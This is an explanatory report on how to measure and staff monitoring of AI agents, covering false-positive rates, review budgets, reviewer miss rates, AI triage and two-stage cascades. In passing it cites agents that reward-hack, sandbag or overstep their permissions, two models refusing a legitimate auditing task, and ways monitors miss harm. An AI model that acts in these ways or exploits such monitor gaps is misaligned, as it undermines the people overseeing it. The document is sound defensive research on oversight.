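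AUROC also doesn't determine the error rates at a given threshold. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking, which means satisfying an evaluation without doing the intended task. Three models had AUROCs of about 0.96, but at the same threshold they wrongly flagged 2.2%, 3.5% and 9.4% of benign transcripts. The third model was tested on fewer transcripts. Quan and colleagues also warn that pooling several datasets can inflate AUROC, because part of the score then comes from separating easy harmful cases in one dataset from easy benign cases in another.

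*PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, recommends reporting recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, on which the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. This is good advice, though a deployment as large as the running example would also need recall at rates of 0.01% and 0.001%.

### Re-weighting a balanced test

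Suppose the company tests its monitor on 500 harmful and 500 benign trajectories. The monitor flags 450 of the harmful ones and 5 of the benign ones, so its precision in the test is 450 / 455, or 98.9%.

To predict precision in use, the company can weight each test case by the number of real trajectories it represents. There are 999,990 benign trajectories a day, so each benign test case represents about 2,000 of them. The 500 harmful test cases represent only 10 real trajectories a day, or 0.02 each. With these weights, the 5 false alarms become about 10,000 a day, the 450 detections become 9, and precision falls to 0.09%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from recall and the false-positive rate.

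This works only if the harmful and benign cases in the test resemble those in use. It also multiplies any error in the test: one more false alarm among the 500 benign cases adds 2,000 false alarms a day to the forecast.

An alternative is to discard harmful test cases until the test set has a realistic prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and for one detector the uncertainty interval for average precision was about 2.5 times as wide as with re-weighting. The method is impractical at a prevalence of 10 in a million, because a test set with even one harmful case would need about 100,000 benign ones.

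Re-weighting precision for a different prevalence takes one line of arithmetic and changes what many published results appear to mean. *StepShield* reports a precision of 60% for its best detector, which has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, and describes the 8.1% share of rogue cases in its test set as realistic. The same detector would have a precision of 1.7% at a prevalence of 0.1%, and 0.017% at a prevalence of 10 in a million. In the running example, the best false-positive rate in *RH-Detect*, 2.2%, would produce 22,000 false alerts a day alongside at most 10 true ones.

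### F1 and similar scores

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Since precision depends on prevalence, so does F1. The running monitor's F1 is 0.94 at a prevalence of 50%, but 0.002 at the prevalence found in use.

More seriously, F1 can lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. The next table returns to the bell-curve example and adds the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and one minus the false-positive rate.

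| False-positive rate | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 in use | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.001% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Of these six thresholds, the one with the highest F1 in a balanced test has a false-positive rate of 10% and would produce 100,000 false alerts a day. The one with the highest F1 in deployment produces 10 false alerts a day but misses about three-quarters of the harm. Whether the reduction in false alerts justifies the missed harm depends on how serious the harm is, which F1 does not measure.

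The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on overseeing models through their written reasoning, uses the g-mean instead of the F1 score. The F1 score depends on how often the agent misbehaves as well as on the quality of the monitor, whereas the g-mean doesn't change with prevalence. The g-mean is therefore better for comparing monitors across agents, but it is no better for choosing a threshold when harm is rare, because it gives equal scores to the first two rows, which differ by 90,000 false alerts a day.

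Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on prevalence. They also point out that operators don't usually choose a threshold to reach a certain precision. Operators have a limited capacity for review, which determines the false-positive rate they can handle.

### The Oxford benchmark and its harm window

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built their benchmark from about 6,200 transcripts and used it to test 17 monitor configurations. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In decomposition attacks, a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocuous on their own. In prompt injection attacks, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool. The benchmark also includes benign transcripts and refusals by the agent. One language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools, so the results may not carry over fully to real agents.

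The main measure, recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, counts a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript as a detection, even if the flag comes after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a stricter measure, which counts a detection only if the monitor's first flag falls inside a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In a 72-message transcript about stealing passwords, for example, the window opens when the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email and closes 43 messages later, when it mails out the stolen data.

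The table compares two monitors that read the full conversation. One rates the intent of the requests as a whole, and the other rates only the agent's current action. The last two columns may use different thresholds.

| Attack | What the monitor rates | AUROC | Recall | First flag inside window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Decomposition | Agent's action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
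| Injection | Overall intent | 0.521 | No valid threshold | – |
| Injection | Agent's action | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |

For decomposition attacks, nearly all the lost credit came from flags raised before the window opened, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Early flags are less of a problem than late ones if a human will review the transcript anyway. They matter more when the monitor blocks actions, because an early flag then stops work that may still be legitimate. The figures for flags inside the window are also somewhat optimistic, since choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered them by about 12 percentage points on average for decomposition attacks.

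### The floor on false positives

The monitor that rated overall intent had no valid threshold for injection attacks because too many benign transcripts shared its top score. Pramod and colleagues found that 63% of benign transcripts received the maximum score of 10, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least 63% of them. For another monitor, this minimum was 86%. This is probably because the benign transcripts in this part of the benchmark contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent refused them, so a monitor that judged the text and not the action had little to distinguish them by.

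Even a much smaller floor would matter in a large deployment. If 0.1% of benign trajectories received a score of 10 out of 10, the company in the running example could not get below 1,000 false alerts a day without switching off the monitor. A false-positive rate of 0.001% would require that no more than 10 benign trajectories a day receive the top score.

Developers can break ties with finer scores, for example by averaging several ratings or by using the probability the model assigns to its verdict. This helps only if the finer scores tend to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Otherwise, the operator can review a random sample of the tied cases. With a floor of 63% and a limit of 10%, the operator could review about one tied case in six, so recall could be at most 16%.

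### Is a 10% limit strict enough?

A limit of 10% is far too loose for a large deployment. In the running example, it permits 100,000 false alerts a day, so precision would be only 0.01% even with perfect recall. Pramod and colleagues note that earlier research on controlling untrusted AI systems allowed audits of 2% of trajectories, which would still mean 20,000 audits a day.

Good recall at a 10% limit is also weak evidence of good recall at a stricter one. In the bell-curve example, recall falls from 99% at 10% to 70% at 0.1% and 26% at 0.001%. Recall would fall faster for monitors whose highest scores for benign actions overlap more with their scores for harmful ones.

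The limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, which is the benchmark's purpose. A much stricter limit, such as 0.1%, would have been impossible to test, because the evaluation used about 525 benign transcripts for decomposition attacks, and 0.1% of those is half a transcript. The benchmark's limit could also suit a pilot with 200 trajectories a day, where it means 20 false alerts a day, or a cheap first monitor that passes its flags to a better one.

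### Maximising recall under a cap

The first of two common rules for choosing a threshold is to set the highest acceptable false-positive rate and then catch as much harm as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that it assumes the prior probabilities (here, the prevalence) are unknown.

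The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the rule with the highest recall under such a cap on false alarms. For each score, the rule divides the probability of that score among harmful cases by its probability among benign ones. It flags the cases with the highest ratio first, because they add the most recall per false alarm, and works down until it reaches the cap. If flagging every case tied at the boundary would exceed the cap, it flags a random share of them.

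The operator runs the monitor on benign traffic, sorts the scores and sets the threshold so that the share of cases at or above it stays within the cap, with a margin for chance variation. The operator needs to recheck the threshold when the traffic changes. Gao set thresholds to keep false alarms below 10% on one benchmark, but the rate on new test cases was 19% to 20%. Abbasi and colleagues found a larger shift in one detector, whose false-positive rate was 19% on familiar work and 50% to 72% on a type of work missing from its training data.

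A cap is defensible when review capacity is fixed, when nobody has a credible estimate of prevalence, or when the harm is too severe or too contested to give a numerical value. An outside evaluator can also check a cap more easily, because measuring both error rates doesn't require knowing how often agents misbehave. The main weakness of a cap is that it doesn't guarantee any level of recall, so a requirement also needs a minimum recall. Gao, for example, set a minimum of 80% in advance, and none of the monitors reached it at both the 5% and 10% limits.

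### Comparing harm avoided with the cost of review

The second rule sets the threshold by weighing costs, as Ulvila and Gaffney did for intrusion detectors. The operator flags a trajectory when:

probability of harm × harm avoided by a review > cost of the review

The probability here applies to a trajectory with that particular score, and the harm avoided allows for reviewers' mistakes and delays.

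Suppose a review costs $5 and catching a harmful trajectory avoids $50,000 of damage. A trajectory is worth reviewing if its probability of harm is above 1 in 10,000. Since the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, its score must be at least 10 times as likely among harmful trajectories as among benign ones. In the bell-curve example, that threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 0.7% and a recall of 88%. If the damage were only $5,000, the best false-positive rate would be about 0.1% and recall would be 70%.

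The rule applies to the least suspicious trajectory that the monitor flags, so the average cost of finding a harmful trajectory can be badly misleading. If each harmful trajectory would do $50,000 of damage, the company would do better with a slightly higher threshold than the one that gives a 1% false-positive rate. Only about 1 in 15,000 of the trajectories that score just above that threshold is harmful, so finding one among them costs about $76,000, even though the average across all alerts is roughly $5,600.

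By the same calculation, a company that chooses a cap of 1% in this example is acting as if each additional catch were worth $76,000. The cap is too loose if the company would not pay that much, and too strict if preventing the harm is worth far more.

Weighing missed harm against false alarms in this way is defensible when harmful actions are frequent enough for their rate to be estimated, the damage they do is limited and reasonably well known, and the amount of review can expand or contract. Accidental file deletion is a good candidate. So is a blocking monitor whose false alarms each make the agent retry once, since the operator can measure the effect of those retries directly.

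Setting the threshold from cost estimates is much harder to defend for rare catastrophes. In the $50,000 example, lowering the prevalence from 10 in a million to 1 in a million would move the threshold as far as lowering the damage to $5,000. For a catastrophe, both numbers may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and an analyst could justify almost any threshold by adjusting them. The rule can also require more review than is possible. At a prevalence of 10 in a million, once the harm avoided exceeds $500,000, even a trajectory picked at random is worth a $5 review, and the company would need to read a large part of its traffic. The number of available reviewers then determines the threshold, and the cost estimates are useful mainly for deciding which alerts the reviewers should read first.

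## How many false alarms human reviewers can handle

When the number of reviewers determines the threshold, a company can calculate the highest false-positive rate it can permit from its staffing.

### The review budget

A review budget is the number of flagged cases that people can examine in a given time. It has to cover true alerts as well as false ones, because reviewers can't tell them apart in advance. Subtracting the expected true alerts leaves the number of false alerts there is time for, and dividing that by the number of benign cases gives the limit:

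highest false-positive rate = (reviewers × cases per reviewer − expected true alerts) / benign cases

Suppose the company in the running example has five reviewers on duty each day and each can check 40 alerts, for a total of 200. With 90% recall, 9 alerts a day are true, so the reviewers can handle at most 191 false ones from the 999,990 benign trajectories. That is about 1.9 false positives per 10,000 benign trajectories. At that limit, 4.5% of alerts (9 of 200) are true. The original monitor's false positive rate of 1% is about 50 times too high, and checking all of its alerts would take about 250 reviewers.

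This calculation assumes 90% recall. The table's last column shows the recall that the monitor in the bell-curve example would still have if the company raised its threshold to fit each budget.

| Situation | Alerts examined per day | Highest false-positive rate, at 90% recall | Precision, at 90% recall | Recall of bell-curve monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers | 200 | 1.9 per 10,000 | 4.5% | 52% |
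| Ten reviewers | 400 | 3.9 per 10,000 | 2.3% | 60% |
| Five reviewers, twice as long per case | 100 | 0.9 per 10,000 | 9% | 45% |
| Five reviewers, volume doubled | 200 | 0.9 per 10,000 | 9% | 45% |

Doubling the staff raises the bell-curve monitor's recall by only 8 percentage points, or less than one extra detection a day.

The formula can also give a negative answer. At the pace of Anthropic's researchers in April 2026, about 7 trajectories a day, the company in the running example couldn't get through its 9 true alerts a day, even if its monitor never raised a false alarm.

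The number of cases each reviewer can handle is often the least reliable input. Forty cases in an eight-hour shift allows 12 minutes for each, enough to read about 3,000 words. Agent transcripts can be far longer. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Reviewers can read only extracts or summaries of such transcripts, so a staffing figure is of little use unless it specifies which they read.

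### Growth, bursts and backlogs

If volume doubles and staffing doesn't, the company can raise the threshold or let alerts accumulate. If it raises the threshold in the bell-curve example, the monitor misses about 11 harmful trajectories a day instead of 5, because there are twice as many harmful trajectories and it catches a smaller share of them.

If the company keeps the old threshold, about 400 alerts arrive each day and reviewers examine 200. After 30 days, 6,000 alerts are waiting, and reviewers who take them in order will reach a new alert 30 days after it arrives. Discarding the excess at random keeps the queue short, but reviewers then miss half of the true alerts.

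Bursts of alerts create backlogs even when the average load is manageable, because reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet day for a busy one. The number of days needed to clear a burst is its size divided by the team's spare daily capacity. After 2,000 extra alerts, a team that can examine 200 a day would need 200 days to catch up if it normally received 190 a day, or 50 days if it normally received 160. A company that expects bursts should therefore put less than its full capacity into the formula. Planning for 160 alerts a day lowers the limit to about 1.5 per 10,000.

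### When review comes too late

A harmful trajectory counts as caught if the monitor flags it, even if nobody reads the alert until the damage is done. Suppose 200 alerts arrive evenly over 24 hours and all five reviewers work the same eight-hour shift. About 133 alerts are waiting when they start. If they read the oldest first, they clear the backlog just as the shift ends, and only alerts from the last hour and a half, about 6% of the total, get a response within an hour. If stolen data can't be recovered more than an hour after the alert, review would stop about 6% of the thefts that the monitor flags, even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

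Reading the newest alerts first would raise that share to about 36%, but the other alerts would wait longer. The company could instead pause each agent until someone has read its alert. With the oldest-first queue, this would stop 191 benign tasks a day for an average of eight hours.

GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection. If a monitor is supposed to prevent harm, its requirements should limit that time to less than the harm takes. For a monitor that only gathers evidence about how a model behaves, a delay of several days may be acceptable.

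### A cap on alerts is different from a precision target

A cap limits how many alerts reach reviewers, while a precision target sets the share of alerts that must be true. A small pilot can meet the cap but miss the precision target. With 1,000 trajectories a day and a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor raises about 10 alerts a day. One person can easily check that many, but nearly all of them are false.

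The two rules can also give different thresholds for the same monitor. To make at least half of its alerts true, the bell-curve monitor would need a threshold so high that it caught only 13% of harmful trajectories. It would raise two or three alerts a day, although reviewers have time for 200. If the company lowered the threshold until the monitor raised 200 alerts a day, it would catch 52% of harmful trajectories, although only 2.6% of alerts would be true. With the precision target, the company would therefore miss about four more harmful trajectories a day.

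On a day with an unusual amount of harm, a monitor can have high precision and still raise more alerts than reviewers can read. If 1,000 trajectories were harmful, a monitor with 90% recall that met the limit of 1.9 false alarms per 10,000 would raise about 1,090 alerts, 82% of them true. Reviewers could read fewer than a fifth of the alerts. A system that automatically raised its threshold to stay under the cap would discard hundreds of true alerts. The cap should therefore apply to false alarms under normal conditions, with a separate plan for emergencies, such as pausing the agents.

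The rate of harmful actions is uncertain, so a requirement is better based on how many alerts reviewers can check than on a precision target. The best argument for a precision target is that reviewers may read less carefully when almost every alert is false.

### Reviewers miss rare targets

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they open. But reviewers have their own recall and false-positive rate, and experiments on visual search suggest that their recall falls when targets are rare.

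In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. When they cut the prevalence from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

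Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, assembled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). They say studies consistently find that when targets are rarer, people's ability to tell them from other items changes little, but people demand more evidence before reporting one. This usually reduces their false alarms. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner.

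Lapses of attention may be another reason people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50% and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rarer. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed much the same pattern as novices. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, the miss rate was 29% when targets made up half of the cases and 13% when they were more common, with no significant difference between trainees and novices. Comparing fingerprints is closer to reading transcripts because it calls for a judgement about evidence in plain view, but even the lower prevalence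 in that study was far higher than a reviewer of AI agents would face.

Miss rates can be even higher in real workplaces. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because some real targets are also very hard to see.

If reviewers in the running example missed 30% of the harmful transcripts they opened, they would recognise about 6 of the 9 true alerts each day. Overall recall would fall from 90% to 63%.

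### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or less carefully, after many false or unimportant alerts. The best-known examples come from hospitals. Voss reports on a personal blog that 85% to 99% of clinical monitor alarms are false or require no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has warned about the problem since 2013.

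Computer security teams face similar loads. According to slides from The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, the average security operations centre receives more than 960 alerts a day, of which 50% to 80% are false. At 12 minutes each, those alerts would occupy 24 reviewers. The figures come from security companies, which have an interest in making the problem look large. Neither these figures nor the hospital ones show how much detection falls as false alarms increase, so they can't be used to set a maximum safe number of alerts.

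People who supervise AI agents show signs of the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment performed poorly, which fits this account, but that result alone can't show whether the cause was fatigue, carelessness or lack of expertise.

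### Would the same happen with agent transcripts?

Reviewers see only flagged cases, so the relevant figure for them is the monitor's precision. At 4.5% precision, a reviewer who reads 40 alerts a day will see about two harmful cases, a rate within the range psychologists have tested. If the company kept the 1% false-positive rate and its reviewers read a random sample of alerts, each would see a harmful case about once in 28 working days. That is rarer than cancer in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cases per 1,000 women in North America.

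Reading a transcript also resembles screening in that the material stays in front of the reviewer, who decides when to stop looking. Someone who has found nothing in the last hundred transcripts may well stop sooner. However, the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, not long documents. A monitor can direct the reviewer to a suspicious step, which shortens the search but may discourage the reviewer from reading the rest.

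The effect could even reverse when it is hard to decide what counts as harmful. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline items one at a time. As examples of a category became rarer, people applied it more broadly if they got no feedback and more narrowly if they got feedback on each answer. Transcript reviewers have to find a suspicious step and then decide whether it was a violation, and they seldom learn about their misses, so some might start to treat trivial oddities as misconduct.

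In a more direct study by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors did little better than chance on AI research transcripts. People can therefore do badly at this work for reasons other than the rarity of harmful cases. A company should expect its reviewers to miss some harmful cases, but it needs to measure the miss rate on its own transcripts rather than copy the 30% rate from visual search into a safety case.

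### Inserting known test cases

Companies can measure reviewers' recall by putting known harmful transcripts into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their synthetic attacks reach human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. The second figure estimates reviewers' recall. If reviewers escalate 70 of 100 test cases, the estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

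Many countries require airports to use a similar system, called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Test cases may also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Each student completed 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T, once with 50 extra trials and once without. For about half of the students, the extra trials were scattered through the session and all contained a T. The others did the extra trials in a single block in the middle, and half of those trials contained a T. All students received feedback only on the extra trials. Both methods raised detection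 on the ordinary trials without a significant increase in false alarms.

The benefit depended on how closely the test cases resembled the real targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit was larger for the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Test cases about deleted files might therefore do little to help reviewers notice subtle sabotage. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was unlikely to explain the benefit. If so, a company that measures its reviewers' recall with frequent test cases and then stops inserting them will probably overestimate their recall afterwards.

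Becker and colleagues added one test case for every five real ones. At that rate, 33 of the 200 daily reviews would go to test cases, and the highest permitted false-positive rate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6 per 10,000. Writing realistic cases also takes work, and if reviewers learn to recognise them, their scores will overstate how well they judge real cases. Fewer test cases would be enough to measure reviewers' performance, though they might not improve vigilance.

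Other remedies have worked less well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, seven experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found only one that improved detection: short periods when targets were common and searchers received feedback. These periods also increased false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for having two people search. Having a second person review every alert would also halve the number of alerts the team could examine.

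### Grouping and ranking alerts

If an unusual backup job triggers 50 alerts a day, a reviewer can examine one and close the rest. This saves 49 reviews, almost a quarter of the daily budget in the running example. But one of the 50 may be a harmful trajectory, and a reviewer who picks a case at random would have only a 2% chance of finding it. Grouping is safer when the cases share commands and a destination than when they only triggered the same rule. Even then, somebody still needs to examine a few cases from each large group.

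Ranking gives reviewers the most important alerts first. If the ranking uses only the monitor's suspicion score, reading the top 200 alerts is the same as raising the threshold until 200 remain. Ranking by severity as well can help, because a moderately suspicious transfer of passwords may deserve attention before an obvious deletion of a scratch file. But if the monitor rates a serious harm as minor, the alert will fall to the bottom of the list and reviewers won't read it.

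The company could reserve 20 of its 200 daily reviews for a random sample of low-ranked alerts. For the bell-curve monitor at a 1% false-positive rate, about 9,800 alerts a day fall below the top 200, and roughly 4 of them are true. Twenty random reviews a day would find one true alert about every four months. This sample can expose a badly flawed ranking, but it will catch very little of the harm in the alerts that reviewers skip.

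### Using AI to triage alerts

A second AI system could also examine alerts and pass only the most worrying to human reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response. In an earlier OpenAI system, according to the website LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts that required human review. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level.

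Hall and Thompson tested how well AI models can audit transcripts, using MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built from agents' attempts at software and research tasks. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. METR's staff and contractors checked 2,690 of them by hand, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained behaviour of interest. METR had found that the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad behaviour at a false-positive rate of 5%.

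Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors can be very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but that using the models they tested to catch nearly every case does not seem feasible.

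A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% recall for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about 3.3% of transcripts were harmful. At the running example's prevalence of 10 in a million, the same monitor would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day for 10 real catches. METR warns that the frequencies in its dataset are not a meaningful measure of how often agents misbehave.

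The recall figures are also limited because MALT contains only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, and most of its sandbagging examples come from models that METR had instructed to sandbag. METR warns that these prompted examples are often obvious.

Such an auditor would still help as a second check. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would reduce the 10,000 daily false alerts in the running example to 500, while keeping 7 to 9 of the 9 true ones. Those 500 would still be two and a half times what five reviewers can read. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the false alerts that reach the auditor are benign cases that another model has already flagged.

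AI triage can also be expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation, or about $300 per transcript, although the analysis also covered about 1.2 million file fragments. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it used AI to search more than 140,000 transcripts for incidents. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that the AI reviewer missed the behaviour it was looking for, flagging about 1% of an agent's actions when it could see the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. Most of those actions would never have reached a human reviewer, so test cases inserted after the triage stage could not have revealed the failure. Companies that rely on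 AI triage need to insert test cases before it and have people read a sample of what it dismisses.

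## Monitoring in stages

The five reviewers in the running example can handle 1.9 false positives per 10,000 benign trajectories, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 50 times that many. A company can narrow the gap with a cascade, which runs two monitors in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens every trajectory, and the second, which is more careful and uses more compute, examines only those the first one flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object-detection system by Viola and Jones, in which one layer quickly rejected most negative examples with little computation and left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

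### How a first stage raises prevalence

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful trajectories and 10% of benign ones. Reviewers could not check the 100,000 false alerts this produces each day, but a second monitor can. Suppose the second monitor flags 92% of the harmful trajectories it receives and 0.19% of the benign ones it receives.

| Trajectories | Harmful per day | Benign per day | Share harmful |
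|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9.8 | 99,999 | 0.0098% |
| Flagged by both stages | 9.0 | 190 | 4.5% |

Reviewers now receive about 9 true alerts and 190 false ones a day, just within their budget of 200. Together the two stages have a recall of 90% (0.98 × 0.92) and a false-positive rate of 0.019% (0.10 × 0.0019).

The first stage helps because it removes 90% of the benign trajectories and only 2% of the harmful ones. Its likelihood ratio is 9.8, so the odds of harm rise from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 10,200 before the second stage runs. The second stage has a likelihood ratio of about 484, which raises the odds to about 1 to 21. If the second stage ran on all traffic with the same error rates, it would produce 1,900 false alerts a day.

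The 0.19% false-positive rate is hard to meet because it applies to the tenth of benign trajectories that the first stage scores as most suspicious. A monitor that flags 0.19% of ordinary benign traffic would probably flag a larger share of these. Developers therefore need to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on trajectories the first stage has flagged.

The second stage of Anthropic's monitor in Claude Code falls far short of the one in the example. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons before it decides. Anthropic found that the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and that both stages together flagged 0.4%, so the second stage upheld about 1 in 21 of the false alarms it received. But it also cleared about 11% of the harmful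 actions the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

These figures give Anthropic's second stage a likelihood ratio of about 19, compared with 484 in the example. If the full monitor's error rates also held for whole trajectories, the company in the running example would have about 4,000 false alerts a day. The example shows how accurate a second stage would have to be for five reviewers to handle the alerts, but a company can't assume that the second stage it adds will be that accurate.

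### What staging saves

The average cost of monitoring a trajectory is:

cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If the first stage costs $0.001 per trajectory and the second costs $0.05, running the second on everything costs $50,000 a day. The cascade costs about $6,000 a day, with $1,000 for the first stage and about $5,000 for the second.

When harm is rare, the share of steps that the first stage passes on is close to that stage's false-positive rate and hardly depends on prevalence. *StepShield* reports a cascade in which simple text-matching rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and a language model judged the rest. As the share of rogue cases rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. This calculation covers only the cost of running the cascade. When the rules wrongly clear a harmful step, the cascade saves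 the cost of a language-model check but misses the step.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports similar figures for a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system classifies exchanges between users and Claude, not the actions of agents, and a flag leads to a refusal instead of a human review.

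In the paper's first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. For every unit of compute the first stage used, the second therefore used about 0.3, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Passing on less traffic could have saved at most the other 23%. To save more, the developers needed a first stage that used less compute.

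The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage, which takes almost no computation to run. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system needs over 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every exchange, and about 8 times less than the first two-stage version. Staging accounts for only part of the saving, since an updated second-stage classifier alone had cut computation by a factor of three.

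Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of production traffic without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier paper had reported 0.38% for the previous generation of classifiers. The improvement is probably smaller than the gap between those figures, because Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the previous system. Their first two-stage version flagged slightly less traffic than the final system, 0.036%, but took much more compute to run.

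A flag rate of 0.05% is low enough for a system that refuses automatically, but in the running example it would produce 500 alerts a day, two and a half times as many as the reviewers can read. The flag rate also doesn't measure recall.

Combining the scores from both stages, as the final system does, would also suit agent monitors. When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the system gives the probe's score a weight of 55% and the classifier's a weight of 45%. A cascade that uses only the second stage's score loses information about how far a case exceeded the first threshold.

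### End-to-end recall

A company that relies on people to respond to alerts needs to know how many harmful cases those people recognise. End-to-end recall is the share of all harmful cases that the monitor receives, every stage flags, and a reviewer recognises.

The formula follows from counting. Multiplying the number of harmful cases by coverage gives the number that the first stage sees. Multiplying that by the first stage's recall gives the number that the second stage receives, and so on. Dividing the final count by the original number gives:

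end-to-end recall = coverage × first-stage recall × second-stage recall × reviewer recall

Each recall in this formula is conditional, meaning it covers only the harmful cases that reach that point. The second stage's recall is the share of harmful cases flagged by the first stage that the second stage also flags. Reviewer recall is the share of harmful cases flagged by both stages that reviewers recognise as harmful.

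Suppose that 95% of harmful trajectories reach the monitors, the two stages perform as before, and reviewers miss 30% of the harmful transcripts they open.

| Step | Rate | Harmful trajectories remaining, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 9.5 |
| First stage | 98% | 9.3 |
| Second stage | 92% | 8.6 |
| Reviewers | 70% | 6.0 |

End-to-end recall is 60%, although both monitors have a recall above 90%. A perfect second stage would raise it only to 65%, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 86%. Four equally good steps would each need a success rate of about 97.4% for end-to-end recall to reach 90%.

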